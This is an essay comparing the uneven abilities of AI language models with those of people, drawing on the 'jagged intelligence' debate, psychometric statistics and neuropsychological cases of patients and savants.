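# Whether the uneven abilities of AI systems differ in kind from the uneven abilities of people

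## Uneven people, uneven AI systems, and what a difference in kind would be

People are better at some things than at others, and so are AI systems. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can outdo specialists at some tasks and fail at others that most people find trivial. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a system's abilities are uneven when judged against what people find easy or hard.

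People disagree about how strange the unevenness of AI systems is. On one view, no human has ever had this combination of strengths and weaknesses, not even a patient with brain damage or a savant (a person with a developmental disability and one or a few skills far above their general level). On the other view, people are just as uneven but have stopped noticing it. If the first view is right, experience with people is a poor guide to what an AI system will get wrong, whereas if the second is right, a silly mistake by an AI system is about as informative as one by a clever person.

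Two results from November 2026, four days apart, show the pattern that both sides have in mind. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the proof as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, also ran his own checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that neither Lean's own checker nor a second one, written independently by other programmers, found any errors.

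*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, reports the results of 18 models on 544 easy prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models from different companies fail these. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the best model succeeded consistently across variants and repeated runs on 92.4 percent of families. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

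The contrast is real but weaker than it first looks. The proof came from an internal version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes, while the exam score belongs to another company's model. Kelly and colleagues also chose only seed prompts that tripped at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 and made the failure look absurd. The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The scoring is also strict, since a person who slipped at random on two such questions in a hundred would get all four of a set right only 92 percent of the time. However, the models' errors cluster, with 73 percent of the wrong answers in visual perception, which is evidence against random slips.

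In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that a single model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is a user's impression rather than a measurement, though he adds that most of the feedback he had seen was also negative.

### Where the words come from

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues that reports an experiment with management consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) dates the working paper's formal publication to March 2026. The frontier divides tasks that AI does easily from tasks beyond its abilities, and it is jagged because tasks on opposite sides can look equally difficult.

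The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, who posted it on 25 July 2024. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper. Twenty minutes after that, Karpathy admitted that he might have come across the earlier phrase.

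The change of noun from "frontier" to "intelligence" matters more than who gets the credit. A frontier is a line through a set of tasks, which matters to people deciding which tasks to hand over, while intelligence is something a system has. Once Karpathy had applied the word "jagged" to the system instead of the tasks, a comparison with human minds was bound to follow, and he made it in the same post.

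### The two positions

In his 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy described models that solved complex math problems but wrongly identified 9.11 as larger than 9.9, or recognized thousands of species of dogs and flowers but could not determine whether two circles overlap. He wrote that in people, by contrast, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. He did not think the models' failures were fundamental.

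In December 2025, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy reproduced a drawing that shows human intelligence as one spiky outline and AI as another. He liked it because it made the point that human intelligence is also jagged, in its own way. In March 2026, on the podcast No Priors, he compared working with coding agents to talking at once to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old. He said that people are "a lot more coupled" and that you wouldn't find that combination in a person. *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*, by MBI Deep Dives, quotes him more fully as saying that people have much less of this jaggedness, though "they definitely have some".

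Karpathy's remarks are better read as being about different things than as two changes of mind. The 2024 remark is about whether abilities rise and fall together, and the 2025 drawing is about which abilities are high and which are low. "A lot less" describes a difference of degree. Only the remark that one would not meet the combination in a person comes close to claiming a difference in kind. When the host, Sarah Guo, objected that someone can be very good at mathematics and still tell bad jokes, Karpathy agreed, then said that improvement in one domain had not spread to the others as some researchers had promised. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how models develop and does not answer Guo's objection.

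The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* also takes the first position, arguing that one skill can often predict similar skills in people but cannot in AI.

The opposing case comes mostly from essays and blogs. MBI Deep Dives, an investor's newsletter, argues that human intelligence is "just as jagged" and that two habits hide it. People know roughly where they are weak and avoid those subjects, and observers want a consistent picture of a person, so they overlook whatever does not fit. The newsletter's main example is Isaac Newton, who wrote more on alchemy and biblical chronology than on physics and mathematics together. He is a poor example, because nobody could have found the philosopher's stone. His search for it shows uneven judgement about where to spend effort, not failure at an easy task that others managed. The point about avoidance is much stronger, because it concerns how the evidence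 comes about. People mostly choose the tests they take in public, whereas users ask AI systems to do everything and post the funniest failures. A mathematician who had to answer every question that strangers sent her might look much more jagged than she does now.

The blog post *we are all spiky* (2025) argues that evolution, exam syllabuses and the measures that institutions reward have shaped human minds too, leaving them with peaks and blind spots. It concedes that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, which is the fact the other side relies on most.

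### Scores, profiles and dissociations

Testing either position requires a way to measure how uneven a profile is, and a few statistical ideas are enough for most of that.

A raw score means little until one knows how other people do. Suppose a representative sample of adults averages 50 points on a vocabulary test, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 10. Those scores are the test's human norms. A z-score tells how many standard deviations a score lies above or below their mean:

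z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

A score of 70 points has a z-score of +2, and a score of 35 has a z-score of −1.5. A percentile expresses the same standing as the percentage of the sample that scores lower. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, +2 is about the 98th percentile and −1.5 about the 7th.

An ability profile is the set of scores that one person or system gets across many different abilities. Someone at +2 in vocabulary, +1 in arithmetic and −1.5 in recognising faces has a profile with 3.5 standard deviations between top and bottom. Whether that is remarkable depends on the correlation between the tests, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how closely two scores rise and fall together across people. For two tests with correlation r, the gap between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). On the normal curve, a gap of three or more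 then turns up this often:

| Correlation between the two tests | Standard deviation of the gap | People with a gap of 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.41 | about 1 in 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | about 1 in 370 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | about 1 in 470,000 |

The same gap is common in one row and very rare in another. Pointing to a wide gap in a person or a machine therefore settles nothing without saying how closely the two abilities are normally correlated. The number of tests matters too, since a person's best and worst scores will be further apart after thirty tests than after two.

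These odds hold for people with intact brains. Brain injury can produce gaps that look impossible from the table. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another in the same person, as in a stroke patient who can write a sentence but cannot read it back. One such case might only mean that reading is more demanding than writing and so is impaired first. But if a second patient reads well and can no longer write, the two cases form a double dissociation, and difficulty alone cannot explain both, because reading would have to be both harder and easier than writing.

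Z-scores also work badly for very easy and very hard tasks, which are the ones at issue in arguments about AI. Suppose 99 adults in 100 count the mugs in a picture correctly. The mean is then 0.99 and the standard deviation about 0.1, so a failure has a z-score of about −10. But the same failure puts someone in the bottom one percent, and on a normal curve the first percentile lies at about −2.3. One miscounted picture can therefore count as mildly unusual or extreme, depending on which conversion the analyst prefers. For the hardest tasks there is no scale at all. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years, so there are no norms for proving it, and "superhuman" in such a case means only that the result is beyond the range of the human scale.

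### Compared with whom

"People" and "AI systems" both cover a great deal, and much of the disagreement comes from filling them in differently.

Compared with an average adult, a system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts mugs looks bizarre in both its strength and its weakness. Compared with an expert, its strength looks less unusual, but its weakness looks just as strange, because number theorists can count mugs. Compared with a patient, its weakness may look less unusual too. A mathematician with damaged vision might do badly on the kind of prompt on which models in the exam did worst, and nobody would call her mind alien for it. Savants also have large gaps between their abilities, without any injury late in life. A comparison with humanity as a whole is certain to make a model look worse, even though models learn from the writing of enormous numbers of people, because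 somebody can do any given easy task.

The claim that no human has ever had such a profile covers all of these groups, so a single well-documented patient could refute it. The milder claim, that AI systems are more uneven than ordinary adults, could be true even if neurologists have documented such a patient.

On the machine's side, the choice is between a bare model and a model with tools and helpers, and the November pair, the mugs and the proof, has one of each. Kelly and colleagues used only single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model without outside tools. The proof was a joint effort in which, according to International Business Times, Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta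 Magazine*'s contrast between those months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

A model's performance can depend heavily on the software around it. ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, ran the same models inside different programs that control what a model can see and do. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in one program and 38.1 percent in another, and that whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher depended on the program. The choice of model still generally mattered more than the choice of program.

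Part of this unevenness fits an old distinction in psychology between competence, which is what a mind or system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given test under given conditions. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' exam solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently, so much of what they got wrong was within their competence. People also perform below their competence when they are tired or hurried, which is another reason to choose carefully whom to compare.

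### Degree and kind

A pocket calculator's abilities are more uneven than any language model's. It multiplies faster than anyone alive and can do almost nothing else, yet nobody finds this puzzling. Mollick made this comparison in April 2025, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2025), and responded that AI systems show general abilities, including at tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. That seems right, and it explains why their unevenness is puzzling. Nobody expects a calculator to follow a recipe because it can multiply. But when a system converses, writes and reasons, people draw the same inferences about it that they draw about one another, and are shocked when one of them turns out to be wrong.

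When a person succeeds at one task, we can reasonably expect certain things of them at others. Someone who can explain a proof can also count to twenty, and someone who summarises one book accurately will not usually make up the contents of the next. We could define a difference between AI systems and people as one of kind if inferences like these fail for AI systems, and as one of degree if they still hold, but with larger gaps and more exceptions.

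Suppose scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5. If someone scores 3 standard deviations above the mean on the first test, the best guess for their second score is 1.5 above, and fewer than one such person in 30,000 will score more than 2 below. If one in a hundred AI systems with the same first score fell that low on the second test, inferring the second score from the first would be less reliable for AI systems than for people, but still worthwhile. If an AI system's first score gave no information about its second, there would be no basis for the inference.

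Some cases will still fall between these two under this definition. The definition also makes the verdict depend on which people have been studied, since a newly described patient could change it from a difference in kind to one of degree. That seems acceptable, because the claim is about what has never been found in a human being.

Researchers have argued for a century and a half about whether human and animal minds differ in degree or in kind. Charles Darwin held in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree. His evidence was that memory, attention, curiosity and the beginnings of reasoning all occur in other species. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli replied in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They granted that animals perceive relations, such as the likeness between two objects, but argued that animals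 cannot reason about relations between relations, as a person does in seeing that two quite dissimilar pairs of things are related in the same way. They based their case for a discontinuity on this one missing ability, which would explain animals' failures in many areas of cognition. Those failures alone would not have been enough. Even so, they described the discontinuity as one in the degree to which species approximate such reasoning, which shows how hard it is to keep degree and kind apart.

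Two of the commentaries that the journal printed with the paper carry over well to AI. Louis Herman, Robert Uyeyama and Adam Pack offered bottlenose dolphins as a counterexample, writing that they spontaneously combine rules they have already learned when they meet something new. Gary Lupyan accepted much of the evidence about animals but questioned the paper's picture of people. He objected that actual human performance is often closer to that of animals than the paper allowed, and that the rule-governed reasoning it credits to humans may depend heavily on language and other external symbols. Critics of AI can easily make the same mistake by comparing a model's worst answer with the performance of an idealised person who never miscounts anything.

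The animal dispute, though, was about whether animals lack an ability that people have. Hardly anyone now claims that all people have some ability that no AI model shows in any form. The argument about AI systems is over which abilities occur together in one system, and settling it requires tests of those combinations.

### Four tests

The simplest of these tests is range, or whether a system's scores are spread more widely than any person's. This requires giving people and systems the same ability tests, scored against human norms, and comparing the system with the widest human profiles on record, including those of patients and savants. A positive result would mean that we couldn't assume, as we do with people, that a system far above average at one thing is not far below average at another. Taken alone, it would be weak evidence for a difference in kind, because an extreme case can still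 differ only in degree, as the tallest person ever measured did from everyone else.

One test of structure is whether abilities are correlated, and in people they are. As the forum post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* summarises it, someone who does well at one intellectual task will probably do well at another, and factor analysis tends to find a single dominant dimension behind the scores. Psychologists call the first finding the positive manifold and the dimension the general factor. Such a correlation is a property of a population, not of a single AI system, so computing it requires scores from many systems. Karpathy's 2024 sentence also conflated two facts, that a child's abilities all improve with age and that adults who are good at one test tend to be good at others. Either could be true without the other. Models also improve on most things from one generation to the next,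 which could produce a strong correlation among them even if models of the same generation showed none.

Difficulty order is the ranking of tasks from easy to hard, which researchers normally base on how many people succeed at each. Among people the order is fairly dependable within a subject, since those who solve the hard problems mostly solve the easy ones too. The test looks for systems that fail easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same sort. The tasks must be of the same sort because people, too, can fail an easy task of one sort and pass a hard task of another. The Indian Express contrasts the success of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with chatbots that advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, though he needed to take his car there. But mathematics and errands are different sorts of task, and a person can also be good at mathematics and absent-minded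 about errands. Karpathy's examples are closer to what the test needs. He contrasts comparing 9.11 and 9.9 with doing complex mathematics, and judging whether circles overlap with identifying dog breeds, both of which involve looking at a picture. Moravec's paradox, the older observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, is related to this test.

The last of the four tests is self-knowledge, or whether a system can identify its own weaknesses. People often misjudge themselves, but someone who has never learned Portuguese will usually say so when asked to translate it. The Yale Review's essay describes systems that summarise real books accurately and produce equally confident summaries of books that do not exist. In such cases confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, though people routinely treat it as one. Self-knowledge also affects the other tests. If MBI Deep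 Dives is right that people conceal their weak spots by avoiding them, human abilities look more even than those of AI systems partly because people know their own weaknesses better.

The results might not agree. AI systems could have a range of abilities no wider than that of some savants, yet differ from people in which tasks they find harder than others. Or their abilities could correlate as people's do, while they misjudge their own limits far worse than people do. Whether AI systems differ in kind from people would then depend on the inference being made.

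### A person with the same scores

Suppose a woman gets the same items right and the same items wrong as an AI system on every test that anyone has given the system, and makes the same slips when the examiner repeats a question. She contributes to research mathematics, miscounts mugs, and is as sure of her wrong answers as the system is of its own. Would any difference in kind remain?

Because she has the profile, it is no longer true that no human being has ever had it, and no difference remains in range, difficulty order or self-knowledge. A difference in structure would remain, since one unusual person hardly changes a correlation across humanity. Erasing it would take a whole population of people like her.

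The causes may still differ. A neurologist would look for a lesion in her brain or unusual development. In the No Priors interview, Karpathy attributed the system's profile to training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model practise and reward it for success, which works best where a program can check the answer, as with code. Abilities that are harder to score lag behind. He gave the example of chatbots that will work for hours on a programming task but still tell a years-old joke about scientists who don't trust atoms because they make everything up.

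Two profiles with the same scores but different causes will soon diverge on further tests, and an observer who knows the causes can predict how. If damaged vision explains the woman's trouble counting mugs, she will probably also misjudge how many people are in a room, and rewording the question will not help her. If the system fails for lack of suitable training, a few thousand practice pictures might teach it to count mugs but do little to help it with neon signs. It might also succeed as soon as the user rephrases the question, an oddity that the Yale Review's essay considers typical of these systems.

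A stricter match would cover every test anyone could give, in every wording and after every kind of practice. No prediction would then distinguish the woman from the system, and philosophers disagree about what difference, if any, would remain. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine that merely looked up a stored, sensible reply to every possible conversation would have no intelligence, however well it talked. If he is right, two systems can differ in kind even if nothing they do ever shows it. Someone who thinks abilities are purely dispositions to succeed would answer that the woman and the system have the same abilities, and differ only in what they consist of and how they came about.

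No examiner can carry out the stricter match. The four tests can measure differences in scores, but a difference in cause has to be inferred. Its practical use is in predicting performance on tasks that nobody has tried yet.

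## How uneven a single person can be

Neuropsychologists, who test people for signs of brain damage, need to know how uneven healthy people's abilities are. A patient whose memory score is far below her vocabulary score may have had a stroke, or she may always have been like that. David Schretlen, Cynthia Munro and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in *Examining the range of normal intraindividual variability in neuropsychological test performance* (2003). They excluded 54 people with significant health problems from a study of normal ageing and calculated 32 z-scores from 15 tests for each of the remaining 197 adults. They then subtracted each person's lowest score from the highest.

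The most even person's best and worst scores were 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the least even person's were 6.1 apart. Two thirds of the sample had a gap of more than 3. When the researchers dropped each person's best and worst scores, 27 percent still had a gap of more than 3.

If two tests are chosen in advance and their scores correlate at 0.5, only about 1 person in 370 will have scores at least 3 standard deviations apart. Schretlen and colleagues instead measured the gap between each person's highest and lowest of 32 scores. This is the largest gap among 496 possible pairs, so it is more likely to reach 3 standard deviations.

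A simple model shows how much the number of tests matters. Suppose that every pair of scores correlates equally, at r. Each score then has a part that all of the person's scores share and a part specific to the test. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it cancels out of the gap. The specific parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − r), which gives

average gap = d(n) × √(1 − r)

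where d(n) is the average distance between the highest and lowest of n random draws from a standard normal curve.

| Number of tests | d(n) | Average gap if r = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 4.14 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 4.0 |

The value of 0.35 is an assumption, but it fits the data reasonably well. It predicts a typical gap slightly above 3 for Schretlen's 32 measures and about 2 for six tests. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, which used six tests of planning and similar skills, reports gaps of more than 2 in 52 percent of participants and of more than 1 in 96 percent. The number of tests alone could explain why the gaps differ this much between the two studies. For the same reason, an AI system given a hundred tests will look more uneven than people given six, even if its abilities are no more uneven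 than theirs.

Part of every such gap is also luck on the day, since no test measures an ability perfectly. A low z-score on a planning test means doing worse than most people at a moderately hard task rather than failing at a trivial one, so a wide gap in a healthy person is not much like the failures for which people mock AI systems.

### What practice can do

Healthy people can develop much wider gaps through training. *Acquisition of a memory skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes the most famous example, a student known as S.F. He listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them in order. When he got a sequence right, the next was one digit longer. He started at about seven digits, as most people do, and after some 230 hours of practice he could repeat nearly 80.

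S.F., a keen runner, remembered groups of three or four digits as running times. For instance, he turned 3492 into 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. Later he arranged these groups into larger ones. When the researchers switched him from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six.

The standard deviation of adult digit spans is little more than one digit, so 80 digits is something like 50 standard deviations above the mean. S.F. took the letter test well before he reached 80 digits, but running times would have helped him with letters no more at the end than they did after three months. The gap between his digit and letter spans is far larger than any in Schretlen's sample, even though the two tasks look almost identical. Bates (1997), in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, cites the experiment as proof that an ordinary mind can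 do extraordinary things through hard work.

Practice gave S.F. one very high peak without lowering his other abilities, and his letter span was ordinary. His case would settle the range test in favour of people only if a wide gap were enough. AI systems are puzzling because they have peaks but also fail at things nearly everyone can do. In people, failures of that kind mostly come from brain damage or unusual development.

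### What brain damage can do

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had lost large areas of the left side of the brain, two through strokes and one after an infection. All three had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, and their grammar was the most impaired. Each man was shown 60 pictures to name aloud, and the three named one picture in total.

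The researchers tested grammar with sentences such as "The man killed the lion", asking each man to choose between a matching picture and one of the lion killing the man. Guessing would give about 50 right out of 100. The men scored 49, 32 and 38 on spoken sentences and did little better on written ones.

Some arithmetic problems have the same form, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ only in order, like the two sentences about the lion. The men got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such subtractions right. They also got 45, 52 and 43 right out of 64 expressions with brackets, where calculating from left to right gives the wrong answer. Only seven of their combined mistakes came from ignoring the brackets. When asked for larger and larger numbers below 3, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on, and switched between ways of making them larger.

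S.O.'s mathematical ability was not fully intact. He had been a university professor who knew advanced mathematics, but he got only 13 of 20 multiplications and 11 of 20 divisions right, which must be far below his former level. He also kept some grammar, and correctly judged whether a written sentence was grammatical 35 times out of 40. Still, all three men showed a very large contrast between how they handled the lion sentences and how they handled the subtractions.

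A patient with brain damage might struggle with sentences but not sums simply because sentences are harder for any damaged brain. Only a double dissociation, in which another patient has the reverse deficit, can rule that out. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who used the term in a 1955 review of research on vision and touch, also wanted the two deficits to be similarly severe.

Lisa Cipolotti, Brian Butterworth and Gianfranco Denes described the reverse of Varley's cases in *A specific deficit for numbers in a case of dense acalculia* (1991). Their patient, C.G., had kept the accounts of her family's hotel. After a stroke she could not deal with numbers above four, though she still spoke and understood well. No single ranking of language and number skills by difficulty fits both her and Varley's three men.

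Tim Shallice, in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), added that each patient must not only do better at one task than at the other, but also do better at that task than the other patient does. C.G. therefore has to understand sentences better than the men do and calculate worse. She seems to meet both requirements, although different teams tested her and the men, in different languages and on different tasks.

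Varley's results come from only four people, which limits how far they can be generalised. *The independence of language and mathematical reasoning* (Brannon, 2005) treats them as new evidence that the two abilities are functionally and anatomically separate in adults. Varley and colleagues were more cautious. They allowed that a single mechanism might handle structure in both language and mathematics, and that their patients' injuries might have disconnected language from it but not arithmetic. In larger groups of patients, the two abilities usually suffer together, so Varley's patients are exceptions. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that damage to language areas went with poor exact calculation, but that the association disappeared once the analysis allowed for the severity of each patient's aphasia.

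David Plaut made a more basic objection in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Neuropsychologists had tended to conclude from double dissociations that the mind has a separate module for each of the abilities involved. Plaut examined an artificial neural network that read words by way of their meaning and had no separate part for any type of word. One set of connections took the network from letters to a rough meaning, and another, the clean-up pathway, pulled that rough meaning towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Clean-up worked best for concrete words because they had many more features of meaning than abstract words.

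When Plaut damaged the connections from letters to meaning, the network lost more abstract words than concrete ones, because the clean-up pathway could still recover many of the concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more, because they had relied on it most. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, even though it had no module for either.

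The objection matters less for the range test than it may seem, because a patient's scores are equally uneven whether or not the brain has modules. It matters more that Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same part of the network had quite different effects, depending on which connections happened to be removed. A researcher who picked out the most extreme results could have published a striking pair of cases that was partly due to chance. Human case studies are selected in much the same way, since researchers don't write papers about patients whose abilities have all declined by a similar amount.

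### Christopher

Savants are the people most likely to combine exceptional abilities with severe difficulties. One of the best documented is Christopher, an Englishman whom the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli began to study in 1990. *The Signs of a Savant*, by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, reports that he can read, write, speak, understand and translate more than twenty languages, with varying fluency. He cannot play noughts and crosses, and he lives in sheltered accommodation because he cannot look after himself. *Linguistic modularity?* (Smith and Tsimpli, 1991) reports that he has great difficulty even fastening a button.

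His test scores, on scales where 100 is average, include these:

| Test | Age | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wechsler adult scale, verbal | 27 | 98 |
| Wechsler adult scale, performance (mostly visual puzzles) | 27 | 52 |
| Picture vocabulary, English | 28 | 121 |
| Picture vocabulary, German | 28 | 114 |
| Picture vocabulary, French | 28 | 110 |
| Picture vocabulary, Spanish | 28 | 89 |
| Drawing a man | 14 and 32 | 40 and 63 |

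The gap between his verbal and performance scores is 46 points, or about 3 standard deviations on the Wechsler scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The two halves of the scale correlate at roughly 0.75, so only about 1 person in 70,000 would have a gap that wide.

The gap is less exceptional than it sounds, however. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?*, a 2026 study of university students with specific learning disorders, found differences of up to 50 points between two parts of a Wechsler test in the same student. Wide gaps are more likely between those parts than between the verbal and performance halves, because the parts are narrower and correlate less, but these students were still studying for a degree. The 81 points between Christopher's worst drawing score and his English vocabulary score are about 5.4 standard deviations, which is less than the widest gap among Schretlen's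 healthy adults, though they took more tests. Christopher is unusual mainly because his low scores are so low and because he has a talent that none of the tests measures properly.

His talent for languages has flaws. Smith and Tsimpli asked him to translate passages from sixteen languages at sight, and found him reasonably competent in French, German, Greek and Spanish and fair in Norwegian, Polish and Portuguese. His other languages were impressive more for their number than for his fluency. In a Swedish passage, he translated a description of a cat purring on a girl's lap as a cat that "spins in her knee". He added scientists to a Turkish passage about people enjoying themselves on holiday. Smith and Tsimpli remark that he sometimes seemed not to care whether what he said made sense.

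Bates asks whether Christopher is a linguistic savant or a man with normal language and badly impaired spatial skills. She argues that his English needs no special explanation, because healthy children learn most of their grammar before they are three, and even his worst non-verbal scores correspond to a mental age of at least five. She concedes that a diplomat would envy his translations from French, Greek, Spanish, German and Italian. But he spends most of his waking hours on languages, and he came fourth in one translation test when Smith and Tsimpli compared him with 14 college students.

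If Bates is right, his profile combines an ordinary ability that enormous practice has raised very high, as in S.F., with a severe deficit of a kind neurologists know from other patients. His abilities would be just as uneven, but easier to explain. This also suggests that a person could combine other strengths and weaknesses in the same way.

Christopher's results can also depend on how the examiner presents a task. He could repeat only four or five digits when the examiner read them at the usual speed of about one per second, but eight when the examiner read them five times as fast. He also took two tests that require understanding that other people can have false beliefs. He failed versions of the one in which he had to predict where somebody would look for a toy that was moved in their absence, but passed versions of the one in which he had to predict what somebody would expect to find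 in a sweet packet that held a pencil. The Yale Review's essay treats this kind of sensitivity to how a question is put as typical of AI systems, but it can evidently occur in people too.

### Williams syndrome and savant skills in autism

Single cases can't show whether such profiles recur, but Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which a small stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, gave researchers a whole group to study. The IQs of people with the syndrome average between 45 and 60, and many find it very hard to copy a simple pattern, yet they often speak fluently and colourfully. Early reports suggested that their language was far ahead of their general mental level.

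Later research, summarised by Bates, found a much smaller contrast. Older children and adolescents with the syndrome perform close to their mental age on most language tests, and many grammatical problems persist into adulthood. Young children are severely delayed in all aspects of language, and do not begin to develop grammar until their general development matches that of a typical two-year-old. People with the syndrome do have unusually good short-term memory for sounds and an unusual ability to repeat new words. Their abilities are therefore uneven, but much of the striking first impression came from how charmingly they talk.

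Savant skills are more common in autism than Christopher's case might suggest. In *Savant skills in autism*, Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009) studied 137 people with autism, whose average age was 24. They counted a skill if parents described it as outstanding and clearly above both the person's general level and that of the population. They also counted scores on parts of the Wechsler scale that were at least 1 standard deviation above the population mean and 2 above the person's own average. In total, 28.5 percent met at least one criterion. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* reports a similar rate in a larger sample, with 712 of 2,744 children with autism (25.9 percent) having at least one exceptional talent.

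These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a talent. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* lists an earlier study by Bennett and Heaton that found a rate of 42 percent, based on parents' reports of skills that were outstanding given the child's own level of functioning. Even Howlin's stricter test criterion requires only a score that about one person in six reaches. The skills of most people included in these figures would therefore not astonish someone who didn't know about their difficulties.

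Savant skills also don't typically occur in the people with the greatest difficulties, and even among savants it is rare to have a brilliant talent and be able to do almost nothing else. In Howlin's study, nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill. In the larger sample, the children with talents had higher IQs and better social abilities than the rest.

### What a single case can refute

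Nearly all the extreme cases follow injury or atypical development, and they are in the literature because someone found them astonishing, so they are poor evidence about people in general. But one of them is enough to refute the claim that no human being has ever had such a profile, since that claim expressly includes savants and patients.

In 1996, Smith and Tsimpli wrote in Times Higher Education that academics take success in one area to be a good predictor of success in others, and that Christopher makes this assumption problematic. They thought he showed how silly it is to give anyone a single IQ. John Radford, an emeritus professor, replied in a letter questioning how much a single case can show. He wrote that finding a man with one very strong little finger and no other strength would not prove that Daley Thompson had never won the Olympic decathlon.

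Smith and Tsimpli's critic was right that Christopher hardly affects the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Smith and Tsimpli replied in "Complex Christopher" (*Times Higher Education*, 1996) that some people have all-round ability and others are uniformly inept, but that neither is the norm. Schretlen's results support this. The two views are compatible, because test scores can correlate across a population even when most of its members are quite uneven.

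It is hard to defend the general claim that no person has ever had abilities as far apart as an AI system's. S.F. had an enormous gap between two nearly identical tasks, and Christopher translates Polish but cannot play noughts and crosses. A better version of the claim is that no person has combined several superhuman skills with failures at trivial tasks. "Superhuman" here has to mean something like "beyond almost everyone", because if it meant "beyond any human being", the claim would be true by definition.

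On that reading, the best candidate is Kim Peek, the American savant who inspired the film *Rain Man*. Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen reported in *Inside the Mind of a Savant* (2005) that he knew some 9,000 books by heart, could tell people at once what day of the week they were born, and could list the highways, area codes and television stations of towns across the United States. He could also identify hundreds of classical compositions and say when each was first performed. Yet he could not button his clothes or manage daily chores. His overall IQ was 87, but he scored in the superior range on some parts of the test and in the range of intellectual disability on others.

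Peek surpassed almost everyone in several abilities but failed at things most children can do, which refutes the claim as it stands. However, he does not closely resemble an AI system that contributes to research mathematics. Most of his abilities depended on his prodigious memory, and he found abstraction difficult, whereas such a system is strong at abstract reasoning.

Failures of perception in a capable mind are easier to find. In *To See But Not to See* (1987), Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described a man, H.J.A., who could not recognise most objects by sight after a stroke. He could still see them well enough to copy drawings of them, and could describe them in detail when told their names. Shown a drawing of a carrot, he described a solid point with feathery bits and wondered whether it was a kind of brush. Unlike some patients with a deficit, he knew that something was wrong with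 his vision. His intelligence and knowledge were otherwise largely spared, but he would probably have done very badly on pictures of steaming mugs.

No published case seems to combine a visual deficit like H.J.A.'s with mathematical work at the highest level, let alone with absurd failures unrelated to vision as well. This is only weak evidence that such a person is impossible, because so few people do mathematics at that level. Even if 1 person in 10,000 had a deficit like his, which is surely an overestimate, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of 1,000 leading mathematicians had it. Varley's patient S.O., the professor who could subtract but could not tell who had killed the lion, may be the closest case neurologists have found.

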